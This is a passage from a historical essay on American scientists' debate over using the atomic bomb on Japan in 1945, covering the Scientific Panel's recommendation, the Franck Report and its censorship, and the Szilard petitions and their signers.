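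To serve the first aim, the panel recommended telling Russia, France and China, as well as Britain, about the weapon before using it. The United States would say that it had made considerable progress, might have atomic weapons ready during the war, and would welcome suggestions about how to cooperate. This was roughly what Bohr had wanted from Roosevelt and Churchill a year earlier, but it went against the advice Stimson had given Truman ten days before.

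The panel's advice to tell the Allies about the bomb may have had some effect. On 21 June, the Interim Committee recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the weapon at the coming Allied conference at Potsdam, near Berlin. Other scientists had urged the same thing, so the panel cannot take all the credit. The committee's recommendation left out France and China, and at Potsdam Truman only hinted to Stalin that the United States had a powerful new weapon. He did not ask for suggestions about cooperation.

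The panel reported that its colleagues' opinions were "not unanimous". Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, because they hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them now would weaken the American position in later negotiations. Others wanted immediate military use to save American lives. They thought it would also improve international prospects, because they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The panel placed itself closer to the second group and concluded that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

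That summary is reasonably fair to the dissenters, but the panel set a hard test for their proposal when it said it could propose no technical demonstration "likely to bring an end to the war". The Chicago group had wanted a demonstration largely because of what would happen after the war, and one that failed to make Japan surrender might still have helped with international control. The panel also compared only two courses, while the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History lists six that were under consideration that spring, including an attack on a military target and an attack on a city after a warning. The panel did not discuss the terms of surrender or the effect of a Soviet declaration of war. Oppenheimer told his security hearing in 1954 that the panel's members had known next to nothing about the military situation in Japan.

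The panel's four members may not have agreed among themselves either. Only Oppenheimer signed, on behalf of the panel. On 9 August the physicist Karl Darrow recorded that his friend Lawrence had told him after Hiroshima that he had favoured a demonstration. Darrow wanted the note to protect Lawrence from later criticism, which is a reason for caution, but it fits what Lawrence had proposed on 31 May. If the note is accurate, Lawrence either changed his mind or let a document presented as unanimous go out in his name.

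### "No proprietary rights"

The panel ended by writing that "we, as scientific men, have no proprietary rights" in the general questions about using atomic energy. It said its members were among the few citizens who had been able to think about these questions, but had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems.

The word "proprietary" is apt because by 1945 most of the project's scientists had signed their literal property rights over to the government. The panel's point, though, was about democracy, and much of it is right. Designing a weapon does not give someone the authority to decide on a war. According to the Department of Energy, some of the Chicago scientists believed that having built the bomb gave them a right to help determine its use. By that reasoning, DuPont's executives would also have had a claim, as perhaps would the half-million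 people who worked on the plants.

The panel had just given the kind of opinion it said it had no special competence to give. Physicists could judge whether a demonstration would produce a visible explosion, but whether it would end the war, and whether any alternative to bombing a city was "acceptable", were political and military questions. If the disclaimer holds, it weakens the panel's endorsement of military use as much as it weakens the Franck Report. In practice it counted only against the dissenters. Officials who already intended to use the bomb now had the support of four eminent physicists, who had also told them they need not defer to physicists who objected.

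The scientists also had useful things to say, even though they lacked the authority to decide. Experts can normally leave a political question to the public and its representatives, who can find out what is at stake. In June 1945 secrecy ruled that out, because the public and most of Congress knew nothing about the bomb. Scientists on the project were among the very few people outside the chain of command who could point out a mistake, and some of their concerns, such as how soon another country could build a bomb, fell within their competence. This did not entitle them to a vote, but it gave them a good claim to a proper hearing before the decision. The panel could have made that claim without asserting any right to decide.

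The Scientific Panel's members may have felt they had been given a say. Stimson's committee had said they could tell their staff that they had "complete freedom to present their views". But they agreed with the government on the main question, whether to use the bomb, and nobody with comparable access argued against it, so it is hard to know how much influence that freedom gave them.

### Bard's dissent

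On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its advice to use the bomb at the earliest opportunity, without warning, on an urban and industrial target. It also wanted to revoke a clause of the Quebec agreement, the wartime pact on atomic cooperation, that required Britain and the United States to get each other's consent before using the bomb on anyone else. The clause was still in force on 4 July, when the Combined Policy Committee (1945), which coordinated the Allies' work, recorded Britain's one-sentence agreement to the bomb's use against Japan. Britain therefore had a formal say over the bomb's use, which the scientists never had.

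Ralph Bard, the Navy Department's member of the Interim Committee, then changed his position. On 27 June he wrote a memorandum proposing that Japan get "some preliminary warning", perhaps two or three days before the attack. He cited the United States' standing as a "great humanitarian nation". Bard also thought the Japanese government might be looking for a way to surrender. He suggested that American envoys meet Japanese representatives on the coast of China after Potsdam, tell them about the bomb and Russia's position, and pass on whatever assurances Truman was willing to give about the Emperor.

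Bard's memorandum asked for a warning and for diplomacy, although Arneson later remembered him as a supporter of a demonstration. A warning avoided several of the objections raised at the lunch on 31 May, since it would not use up a bomb or require Japanese observers. It would still have given Japan's air defences some notice, and nobody can say whether Tokyo would have responded. Harrison sent the memorandum to Stimson the next day, but the policy did not change, and none of the three scientists on the committee joined Bard.

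### Did Truman decide?

The written order to drop the bombs is dated 25 July. Groves drafted it, Stimson and Marshall approved it from Potsdam, and General Thomas Handy, acting for Marshall in Washington, sent it to the commander of the bomber force in the Pacific. The commander was to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki after about 3 August, when the weather allowed, and to use further bombs as they became ready. Historians have found no such order signed by Truman. The closest document in his handwriting is a note to Stimson that reads "Release when ready, but not sooner than August 2". Arneson, who flew to Potsdam with the draft that Truman was answering, thought "release" referred to a press statement.

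In a later memorandum, now at the Truman Library, Truman described a more deliberate process. He wrote that he had suggested testing the bomb and then giving Japan a chance to surrender, and that the bombings followed Japan's refusal. The Allies published a demand for surrender on 26 July, but the order to the bomber force had gone out a day earlier, so the attack would go ahead unless Truman stopped it.

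Historians disagree about whether Truman really decided to use the bomb. In Burr's summary, Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin hold that he made "a real decision", choosing between different forms of diplomacy and warfare. Bernstein finds that Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. Robert Norris calls it a decision not to override existing plans. On whether to use the bomb at all, the evidence favours Bernstein and Norris. The assumption goes back at least to 1943, and each committee inherited it from the one before. Truman made some choices within the plan, such as backing Stimson's refusal to target Kyoto.

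There is little good evidence that anyone gave Truman an alternative to consider. The Nuclear Museum says he never heard about the demonstration option. Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard argued for a warning to him in person, but Bard later denied that they had met, and the White House appointment logs support his denial. John McCloy, the Assistant Secretary of War, recalled proposing to Truman on 18 June that the United States tell Japan about the bomb and let it keep the Emperor. In another account of the same meeting, McCloy asked, "Why not use the bomb?"

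In his 2025 book on Truman, *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein argues that Truman was poorly informed and did not understand that the first target was a city full of civilians. His main evidence is Truman's diary entry for 25 July, where Truman wrote that he had told Stimson to aim at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors", and not at women and children. Wellerstein traces the mistake to the argument over Kyoto. Stimson described Kyoto as a civilian place and Hiroshima as a military one, and on this reading Truman believed that by sparing Kyoto he had chosen a purely military target.

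The diary can also be read less generously. Bernstein and Richard Frank, writing before Wellerstein, thought that Truman either failed to grasp the weapon's power or deceived himself about the targets. Truman also had chances to learn the truth. On 6 June Stimson spoke to him about the killing of civilians in the bombing of Japanese cities, and about the difficulty of finding a target for the atomic bomb among cities the Air Force had already burned. Truman could then have asked what surrounded the war plant. Still, he may have heard the warning without taking it in, and he is unlikely to have kept up a pretence in a private diary. Wellerstein's account seems plausible to that extent, though the evidence does not show whether Truman didn't know or didn't want to know.

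If he is right, Truman, who had the most political authority, did not know what the Target Committee had decided in Oppenheimer's office in May. The panel's deference then looks worse than it did in June, because its members had left the political judgement to the people with political authority.

Truman's behaviour after the bombings fits this account. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, he ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express authority. Henry Wallace, by then Secretary of Commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman had told the Cabinet the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. No President had explicitly reserved the decision to himself before, and Truman did so without consulting the Interim Committee or its scientists.

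## What did the Franck Report argue, and what became of it?

The fullest argument against a surprise attack on Japan came from the Met Lab, eight weeks before Hiroshima. On 2 June 1945, Arthur Compton briefed his Chicago staff on the Interim Committee's findings. The briefing led to a flurry of activity, according to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. A committee of seven under James Franck considered the bomb's political and social problems. The other members were Leo Szilard, the physicists Donald Hughes and Joyce Stearns, the chemists Glenn Seaborg and Eugene Rabinowitch, and J. J. Nickson, a physician. They finished their paper, now known as the Franck Report, on 11 June.

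Rabinowitch drafted the sixteen-page Franck Report in about a week. Early drafts dealt almost entirely with controlling atomic energy after the war. He later credited Franck and Szilard with the report's emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan. Historians still read the report mainly because of that emphasis.

Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) began *The Franck Report* by saying that they did not presume to speak authoritatively on national or international policy. But for five years they had been a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind, and they thought this obliged them to speak. Five days later the Scientific Panel disclaimed special competence in very similar terms and then endorsed military use. The Chicago group wanted the country's highest political leaders to weigh the first use of the bomb themselves and not leave it to the military,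 but it did not ask for a vote in the decision.

### Why the American lead would not last

The committee considered how the United States might protect itself without an international agreement and rejected every option, including the obvious one, secrecy. British scientists already knew the basic facts, French physicists could catch up quickly, and Soviet physicists had understood the implications of fission by 1940. The committee expected the Soviet physicists to retrace the American work within a few years, however hard the Army tried to conceal it. Concealment would be harder in peacetime, because the project's staff would scatter to universities and continue closely related research.

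The committee thought that trying to control the world's uranium was no more promising. Western countries controlled the largest known deposits, but not the old mines in Czechoslovakia. The committee also thought it very unlikely that the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the earth's land, had no large reserves. Groves, however, was secretly trying to gain control of the world's supply of thorium, another metal that reactors can turn into bomb material, and he considered control of ores even more important to an American monopoly than secrecy, according to Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*.

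The committee accepted that American industry could build more and better bombs than any other country's, but it did not think a larger stock of "bottled destructive power" would prevent a sudden attack. A weaker rival that feared falling further behind might be tempted to strike first, especially if it suspected American intentions. It could hide bombs in the major American cities in advance and explode them all at once. The United States would have to retaliate by air, perhaps against a country whose people and factories were spread over a vast territory.

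The only other defence the committee could think of was to break up the cities. It calculated that an attacker with ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy at least 500 square miles. At the time, destroying a hundred carefully chosen blocks of five square miles each would have crippled the country. Americans would have to spread out their homes and industries until no 500 square miles were worth attacking. The committee admitted that the difficulties were staggering and raised the idea mainly to show the consequences of having no agreement.

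The government had already heard the Franck Report's central forecast. On 25 April, Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, told Truman it was "practically certain" that the United States could not keep its position indefinitely. Historians cited by Burr think Bush and Conant had sent Stimson their own warning in September 1944 because they were worried by Roosevelt's belief that an Anglo-American monopoly could last. The report's new contribution was the conclusions it drew from that forecast about the first use of the bomb.

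### Two reasons not to surprise Japan

Franck's committee assumed that every government would dread nuclear war. Even the Soviet Union, which had room to disperse its industry, would fear losing Moscow and Leningrad. The committee therefore thought that only mistrust could keep governments from agreeing to prevent such a war, and that the way the United States first revealed the bomb might decide whether an agreement was possible.

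The committee argued that if the government thought international control was achievable, a surprise attack could ruin the chance. Other countries would find it hard to trust a nation that had prepared such a weapon in secret, released it without warning and then proposed to abolish it. The committee suggested exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of all the United Nations, the countries allied against Germany and Japan that were then founding the organisation of the same name. America could then say that it had the weapon, had not used it, and would give it up if others joined in supervising it.

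The Franck Report left open the possibility of bombing Japan afterwards if the United Nations and American public opinion approved, perhaps following an ultimatum to surrender or evacuate a certain region. Other nations would then share responsibility for the decision. This would have given Allied governments considerably more say over the bomb's use than the scientists sought for themselves.

If the government thought control was unlikely, the committee advised putting off even the demonstration. It argued that any public explosion would start the arms race, which the United States had good reason to delay. The material for the bombs of 1945 had taken three years and enormous plants to produce. The committee expected a second stage, in which reactors would convert the common forms of uranium and thorium into bomb material and provide a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Until then,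 it thought it better to leave rivals guessing whether "the thing does work".

This second line of argument is the weaker one. The Franck Report had just called it foolish to rely on secrecy for more than a few years, yet here it favored keeping other countries uncertain for five or six. Its summary conceded that enough might leak out to start the race anyway, although the scientists who wrote it did not know about the Soviet spies. It also conceded that a secret build-up might itself create distrust, and that the public might not pay for more research on a weapon it had never seen.

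The Franck Report says little about moral concerns, although Vaynman (2005), in *Nuclear Time Capsule*, writes that the government dismissed them. The committee did call the bomb an indiscriminate means of destroying civilian life, but mostly argued that using it would lose the United States support abroad and divide opinion at home. It said that the case for delay held "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations". This emphasis may have been tactical, since the committee was writing for the War Department. It also put the committee closer to the officials than its reputation suggests. As Martin Sherwin has argued, in Burr's summary, Franck's committee and Truman's advisers both expected an atomic attack on Japan to shock the Soviet Union. Stimson, who in May had called the bomb the "master card" of American diplomacy, saw an advantage in this, while the committee thought it would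 make the Soviets impossible to negotiate with.

The committee based its view of public opinion on attitudes to poison gas. The United States had large stocks of it, and recent polls showed that Americans would oppose using it even to end the Pacific war sooner. *James Franck* (von Hippel, 2010) says that Franck had helped Germany develop defences against gas in the First World War. The committee also used the comparison to answer the objection that Congress would expect a return on the money spent, arguing that the public had accepted one costly weapon kept only for emergencies and could accept another. But people already loathed gas, and nobody outside the project had heard of the atomic bomb. Most Americans approved of the bombings when they learned of them in August.

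### How would control have worked?

The committee offered two methods of control, which a treaty could combine, as preliminary suggestions for statesmen and lawyers to study. The simpler was to ration uranium ore. Agents of an international control board would live at the mines and measure what came out, and each country would get too little to separate uranium-235 on a large scale. Each would still have enough to make radioactive materials for medicine, industry and research, but not enough for nuclear power, which the committee considered a real drawback.

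The more ambitious method would let countries produce as much as they liked, while inspectors tracked every pound of uranium mined. It required more trust, because a country could legally accumulate bomb material and then break the agreement. One remedy was to dilute the pure material with other isotopes (forms of the same element that differ in weight), leaving it usable in power plants but useless in bombs. The committee thought a country would need two or three years to develop a way of purifying it again, and other governments could use that time to respond. Tracking would also become difficult once reactors repeatedly reused the same pound of material to make more from thorium, so inspectors might have to track thorium too.

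Either way, the committee wanted inspectors to have real powers, and it proposed that any country that tried to obstruct them be treated as having withdrawn from the treaty. "No paper agreement can be sufficient", it wrote, because no nation could stake its existence on another's signature. Vaynman credits the committee with seeing that governments could control the weapon through its materials, since they could not contain the science. This part of the report relied most on what the scientists knew about their own work, and she finds that neither the Interim Committee nor its Scientific Panel seriously considered it.

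### How good were the forecasts?

| Forecast, June 1945 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Others overcome the American head start in three or four years | The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima |
| Others draw even in eight to ten years | The Soviet arsenal did not match the American one in size until the 1970s |
| A bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in about ten years | The Trinity test came close to this five weeks later |
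| A large stockpile in five or six years from converting common uranium and thorium | Thorium never became a significant source of American bombs |

The paper is famous for its first forecast, which was very nearly right. The Soviet test also showed that the Soviet Union could find enough uranium. But the committee expected Soviet physicists to build a bomb from their own research, and they had help from spies, so the date of the test alone does not show how long they would have needed without that help.

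The error about the bomb's power matters more for the argument. The committee thought the first bombs would be small and inefficient, and doubted that they could break Japan's will to resist, especially after ordinary bombing had burned down its largest cities. Groves's report on Trinity, among the documents that Wellerstein published with *The Most Awful Responsibility*, put the explosion at 15,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. In April Groves had given Stimson a range of 5,000 to 20,000 tons for the bombs then expected. Estimates at Los Alamos varied widely, and compartmentalization may have kept the better ones from Chicago, in which case the Army's own rule made its critics' military argument easier to dismiss.

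The committee also underestimated retaliation, expecting that the United States would struggle to hit back because it would depend on aircraft. *Secret Revealed After 18 Years* reported that Bush and Conant had already warned in September 1944 that a rocket or guided missile might one day carry the bomb. American cities stayed where they were, and both superpowers came to rely on the threat of retaliation. An arms race followed Hiroshima, as the committee had warned, but that does not prove that a demonstration would have prevented it.

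### Would a demonstration have worked?

Proposals for a demonstration differed in whom they were meant to convince. *Secret Revealed After 18 Years* describes Bush and Conant's 1944 proposal to explode a bomb over enemy territory or in the United States, then warn Japan that it would be next unless it surrendered. Franck's committee wanted to convince the Allies, to prepare the way for control of the bomb after the war. *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (von Hippel and Yoshida, 2016) points out that the Scientific Panel changed the audience back to Japan.

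For Japan, von Hippel and Yoshida consider a night explosion over Tokyo Bay. The bay is about 15 kilometres across, so a bomb could have exploded over its centre without damaging anything on land, though it might have damaged some ships. The fireball would have been brightest after about 1.5 seconds and faded to a tenth of that by eight seconds, so few officials would have happened to see it. It might have blinded some of those who did, and by morning there would have been nothing to inspect. They think a forested mountainside within 50 kilometres of Tokyo would have been better. People in the city would have seen the flash, and an area of felled and burned trees three kilometres wide would have remained as evidence. They believe this might have done as much to end the war as destroying Hiroshima, which was some 700 kilometres from Tokyo.

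Their own account of what happened after Hiroshima counts against that hope. The army reported the destruction accurately to its leaders, who played it down and reportedly told the cabinet that the explosion could have come from a conventional bomb. Those leaders would have found it easier to explain away a burned forest than a ruined city. Von Hippel and Yoshida also tend to agree with the historians who think the Soviet attack on Japanese-held Manchuria did more than the bombs to bring about surrender. If that is right, a demonstration alone would probably have failed, but the case for bombing the cities is also weaker.

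The supply of bombs was also limited. According to a telegram that reached Stimson at Potsdam on 24 July, also among the documents Wellerstein published, the first bomb of the type tested at Trinity would be ready about 6 August and the second about 24 August. Perhaps three more would follow in September, and seven or more in December. The uranium bomb would be ready at nearly the same time as the first Trinity-type bomb. Using one bomb on a forest would have left a single bomb for most of August. Any delay mattered, since people were dying every week the war went on, but this delay would have been a matter of weeks, and the invasion of Japan was not due until 1 November. The Army was ahead of schedule, and on 10 August Groves expected to have another bomb ready within about a week.

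Arthur Compton had a different objection, which appealed to the Chicago group's own goal of international control. He argued that if nobody used the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what to expect in the next one. On this view, destroying a city would do more to bring about international control than exploding a bomb in a desert. Von Hippel and Yoshida take the argument seriously, and doubt that restraint at the end of a brutal war would have created as strong a taboo against nuclear weapons as the known horror of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did. This is perhaps the hardest objection to answer, but it justifies killing a great many people by the effect on third parties, and nobody in June 1945 could have known that the effect would be restraint.

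Von Hippel and Yoshida think a demonstration might not have headed off the arms race either, given Stalin's paranoia. Under the committee's plan, the United States would have asked the United Nations to approve an attack on Japan. That meant asking the Soviet Union, and it is hard to imagine Truman or Byrnes agreeing to do so. It would also have been awkward for the United States to present the bomb to the world as a weapon it had held back on principle, and then drop it on a city a few weeks later.

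A demonstration was unlikely to end the war. The case for it as a first step towards international control was better, though it depended on a Soviet response that nobody could predict. The committee's reasoning also allowed for finishing the war without the bomb and revealing it afterwards, an option the Scientific Panel's reply does not mention.

### The paper goes to Washington

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, hoping to give it to Stimson. An aide told him that Stimson was out of town, which was untrue, and Franck left it with an assistant, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton attached a cover note. Besides his point about warning the world, he complained that the report ignored "the probable net saving of many lives" if the bomb shortened the war. This was not quite fair, because the report had mentioned the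 saving of American lives and argued that a later nuclear war might take more lives. It had not, however, tried to estimate how many people would die on either side if the war went on. Compton still urged Stimson to study the report, as Burr notes.

Nobody knows whether Stimson read the Franck Report. Von Hippel and Yoshida write that he responded by asking the Scientific Panel for its view, but the request could have come from his staff. On 26 June George Harrison, his deputy on the Interim Committee, sent him a memorandum summarising the report's basic arguments. Harrison added that many of the scientists, including some who did not support the report, wanted the United States to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it. So Stimson probably knew the report's arguments, at least in outline. If he first learned of them from Harrison, he did so after the Scientific Panel had replied and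 five days after the Interim Committee had reaffirmed its advice.

The Franck Report received no reply. Rabinowitch later recalled a feeling that "we were surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall". He said the scientists could write to Washington or even travel there, but they never got a reaction. He and his colleagues had used the proper channels and kept the secret, yet nobody told them that their argument had been considered or gave them a reason for rejecting it.

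### What the censors removed

In January 1946, while Congress was debating who should control atomic energy, Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify the paper. The officer who passed on his request guessed, probably correctly, that the scientists wanted to show they had recognised the problems before the bombs fell. In February the Army sent Rabinowitch eight changes to make. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine edited by Rabinowitch that grew out of Franck's committee, printed the altered text on 1 May.

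Some of the changes protected technical information. The Army removed several references to thorium, presumably because of Groves's secret purchases. The censor also changed a description of the bomb as "a million" times more destructive than the "rocket bomb" to "a thousand". Wellerstein suspects that the larger number hinted at the hydrogen bomb. The arithmetic supports this, since Germany's V-2 rocket carried about a ton of explosive, and a million tons is far beyond anything the Army had in 1945.

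Other cuts had no such excuse. The censors removed a sentence calling the manner of the bomb's first appearance "fateful", another warning that a surprise attack might destroy all chance of an agreement, and the closing plea to treat the bomb's use as a matter of long-range policy. The report had said that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", and the censors changed the phrase to refer to military tactics, perhaps out of irritation. The Army was using its power over technical secrets to edit a political argument while Congress was deciding how much of that power to let it keep.

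The printed text differs from the original in other ways that nobody has fully explained. The edited version, *The "Franck Report"* (1945), dates the 20,000-ton bomb to "at present" instead of "ten years hence". It omits both the sentence doubting that the first bombs could break Japan's resistance and the passage about a second stage of production. These changes made the committee seem better informed about the weapon to readers in 1946 than it had been.

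One sentence stayed hidden much longer, until Wellerstein managed to read it in 2014. In the copy now in the National Archives, someone had crossed it out heavily in ink and typed a row of x's over it. It came straight after the explanation that scientists had hurried to build the bomb because they feared Germany would use one without moral restraint. The Franck Report said that an early, unannounced attack "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein is not completely sure of the word "nascent".

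## What did the Szilard petition ask, and why did it not reach the President?

Szilard had started trying to reach the President before Franck's committee existed. In March 1945 he wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt. Einstein supplied a letter of introduction, although secrecy rules kept Szilard from telling him what the memorandum was about. Szilard warned that using the bomb would probably set off an arms race with the Soviet Union, and that within six years a sudden attack might destroy most large American cities. He wanted the government to consider delaying the bomb's use until it was in a better position to negotiate international control. He also asked for a small Cabinet committee that scientists could report to, because they had no direct contact with policymakers.

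Eleanor Roosevelt gave Szilard an appointment for 8 May. Szilard showed the memorandum to Arthur Compton and expected a scolding for going outside official channels, but Compton said he hoped the President would read it. Five minutes later, Compton's assistant knocked on Szilard's door and told him that President Roosevelt had died.

Szilard knew many people who could have reached Roosevelt, but nobody who could reach Truman. He reasoned that a project as large as the Manhattan Project must employ somebody from Kansas City, where Truman had begun in politics, and three days later he had an appointment at the White House. Truman's appointments secretary, Matt Connelly, read the memorandum and said the President wanted Szilard to see James Byrnes in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Szilard took along Harold Urey and Walter Bartky, the Met Lab's associate director. Truman had picked Byrnes to be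 Secretary of State, but the three men did not know this. They did not understand why they were going to see a private citizen, and wondered whether he would run atomic research after the war.

### The meeting with Byrnes

Szilard told Byrnes that using the bomb on Japan might soon make the Soviet Union an atomic power. Byrnes replied that, according to Groves, there was no uranium in Russia. Szilard disputed this, on much the same grounds as the Franck Report gave a few weeks later. He suggested keeping the bomb secret, and even not testing it, until the government had a policy for the postwar world. Byrnes asked how Szilard would get Congress to pay for atomic research if it saw no results from the two billion dollars already spent.

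Byrnes also thought that American military power might make the Soviet Union more manageable in eastern Europe. He told Szilard that, coming from Hungary, Szilard surely didn't want Soviet troops to stay there indefinitely. Szilard didn't, but he was thinking about an arms race that could destroy both America and Russia, and the remark offended his sense of proportion. He wrote that he was rarely as depressed as on the walk back to the station.

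The story depends on Szilard's memory, recorded about fifteen years later, but it doesn't entirely favour him, because he had come to agree with Byrnes that hiding the bomb would have served no purpose. He thought that governments make policy only under pressure, and that a secret bomb would have put no pressure on anybody.

On the way home, Szilard stopped in Washington to see Oppenheimer, who was there for the Interim Committee's meeting. Oppenheimer told him that the bomb would make a very big bang but had no military significance. He thought the Russians would understand if the United States told them beforehand that it meant to use the bomb on Japan. Szilard answered, "They'll understand it only too well."

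The Army was furious about the trip. Groves summoned Bartky and told him that Szilard had gravely breached security by giving a secret document to Byrnes, who didn't know how to handle one. By Szilard's account, Compton set up Franck's committee partly to calm the uproar by moving the argument into official channels. On 11 June, the day that committee finished its report, nineteen Chicago scientists wrote to Stimson that they regretted Urey's absence from the Scientific Panel, but the panel kept its four members.

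### How the petition changed between 3 and 17 July

By July Szilard no longer expected to change the decision. He thought the Interim Committee was weighted against him and that the scientists could now only put their objections on record. Franck's committee had argued mainly from expediency, so he wanted the new protest to rest on moral grounds. In the letter he circulated with the petition (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), Szilard (1945) reminded his colleagues that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against their country's acts. Those Germans would have risked their lives or liberty by protesting, while scientists on the project risked only the displeasure of the people running it.

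In the first version, dated 3 July, Szilard (1945, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*) asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". He called the bombs a means for the "ruthless annihilation of cities". He also compared the American raids on Japanese cities with the German raids on English ones, which Americans had condemned a few years before. In the body of the text, he allowed only for re-examining the American position if the United States announced its surrender terms and Japan refused them. His request at the end had no exception.

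In the 17 July version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), Szilard moved the exception into the request itself. The petition asked Truman to rule out using the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. If that happened, it asked him to decide for himself in light of the moral responsibilities involved. Szilard now conceded that the country might "find itself forced" to use the weapon. He cut the comparison with German bombing and every direct reference to Japanese cities. He replaced them with a warning about what would happen to American cities if rival powers had the bomb after the war, and an argument that the country with the lead was obliged to show restraint.

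Szilard made these changes because some colleagues had said they would sign a milder text. The first version had attracted leading physicists and many biologists, but hardly any chemists. When he asked the chemists why, they said the only question was whether using the bomb would save more lives than continuing the war without it. The first version flatly opposed using the bomb, so they could not sign it. The second version accepted that the bomb might be justified once Japan had turned down a real offer, and at least eighteen of its signers held chemists' posts.

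The number of signatures rose only from 59 to 70, and Szilard didn't think the increase significant. The softer text also seems to have lost some supporters. Szilard later listed 21 signers of the first version, and six of them are missing from the second. One of the six is Karl Darrow, the physicist who after Hiroshima wrote down Lawrence's claim to have favoured a demonstration.

Neither version asked for a demonstration, though people often speak of the petition together with the Franck Report, which did. Szilard left it out on purpose, because taking a side would have lost him some of the signers. When he handed in the petition, he explained that some signers wanted to put off any demonstration until the government had a policy, while others wanted an early one to avoid arousing distrust abroad.

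### Who signed?

All seventy signers worked at the Met Lab. Gene Dannen, who matched the names to job titles, found several senior people among them, including Szilard (the chief physicist), Bartky, Eugene Wigner, the head of the biology division and an associate director of the chemistry division. But about a third were junior scientists, research assistants or technicians, and two belonged to the Army's Special Engineer Detachment, a unit of soldiers with technical training. About a dozen worked in biology or health.

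Twelve of the best-known signers put their names on a single sheet. *Petition from Leo Szilard and Other Scientists to President Harry S. Truman* (Szilard, 1945) reproduces that sheet, which includes the names of Szilard, Wigner, Bartky and the chemist Robert Mulliken. Only two of the seven members of Franck's committee, Szilard and J. J. Nickson, are among the seventy signers.

Groves's compartmentalization also limited the number of possible signers, because people who didn't know they were making a bomb could hardly object to its use (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb*, 2016). Szilard wrote that because the public knew nothing about the bomb, the people on the project were the only sample of the population able to form an opinion, and that this increased their responsibility.

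### Oak Ridge

Wigner took a copy of the petition to Oak Ridge, where it spread quickly until the military stopped it, arguing that it revealed the existence of a usable bomb. Szilard had heard the same complaint in Chicago, and said he couldn't imagine what the Army thought its scientists believed they were working on. But the Army had some reason to worry, since a typed petition passed around a large secret plant could easily have reached people who didn't know about the bomb.

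Scientists at Clinton Laboratories, the research site at Oak Ridge, also signed their own text. One of them was Howard Gest, a young member of the chemistry division. More than forty years later, he went through the file in the National Archives, and in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* he counted 67 names on the Oak Ridge text and about 150 on all the petitions together. Another variant, dated 13 July, survives in Szilard's papers. The four texts asked for quite different things.

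| Text | Signatures | What had to happen before the United States used the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 3 July | 59 | No use in the present phase of the war |
| Variant of 13 July | 18 | An offer of terms that let Japan develop in peace, a convincing warning about a new weapon, and responsibility shared with the Allies |
| Chicago, 17 July | 70 | Detailed terms published and refused, then a decision by the President on moral grounds |
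| Clinton Laboratories | 67 | A description and demonstration of the bomb, then a chance to surrender |

Only the Oak Ridge group asked for a demonstration, and it wanted one for "the peoples of the world" whatever happened in the war. The 13 July variant was the only one to ask for an explicit warning about a new weapon. So the roughly 150 people who protested didn't all agree on what Truman should do.

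Other people at Oak Ridge addressed a counter-petition to the laboratory's managers, and Szilard kept a copy. They asked whether the men risking their lives in the Pacific were not entitled to the weapons designed for them, and wrote that saving "even a handful of American lives" was reason enough to use the bomb at once. They saw no point in arguing about the morality of one weapon when war itself was so immoral. They also complained that Szilard had endangered the project's security, and said that if his petition could get past the managers, everybody else would feel free to broadcast an opinion too.

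### Los Alamos

Szilard also sent the petition to Los Alamos, where Edward Teller was to collect signatures, but Teller decided not to. In early July, he replied that no amount of protest would save their souls, and that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him (Teller, 1945, *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*). He thought that if Szilard convinced him the moral objections were valid, he ought to stop working rather than start protesting.

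But Teller wasn't convinced, because he saw no chance of outlawing a single weapon. He thought the only hope was to get rid of war, which meant making people understand that the next one would be fatal, and that "actual combat use might even be the best thing" for that purpose. Szilard had made nearly the same argument to Bush in January 1944. Teller added that the accident of having worked out the bomb did not give scientists the responsibility of having a voice in its use. That responsibility belonged to the people as a whole, who could take it up only once the government lifted the secrecy.

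His last point has the same weakness as the Scientific Panel's disclaimer, because secrecy kept the public out of this decision. Teller was consistent, however, in wanting the broad facts published as soon as the war allowed.

Teller later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition by arguing that scientists had no business meddling in political pressure of that kind, and that he was ashamed of having listened. Wellerstein's *Martian Perspectives* (Restricted Data, 2012) contrasts such recollections with Teller's letter. Gest cites Martin Sherwin's finding that Teller may never have disagreed with Oppenheimer on the matter. Both accounts could be true, since Oppenheimer may have spoken to Teller before Teller wrote the letter. But the letter sets out a worked-out view in Teller's own voice and shows no sign of reluctance, so it deserves more weight than his later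 regret.

Gest concluded that Oppenheimer only dissuaded Teller and did not ban the petition, although some writers have said he did. Either way, the petition made no progress at Los Alamos. Lilli Hornig, a chemist there, heard about it and thought it a good idea, but believed the military had decided long before.

### What did the Chicago poll show?

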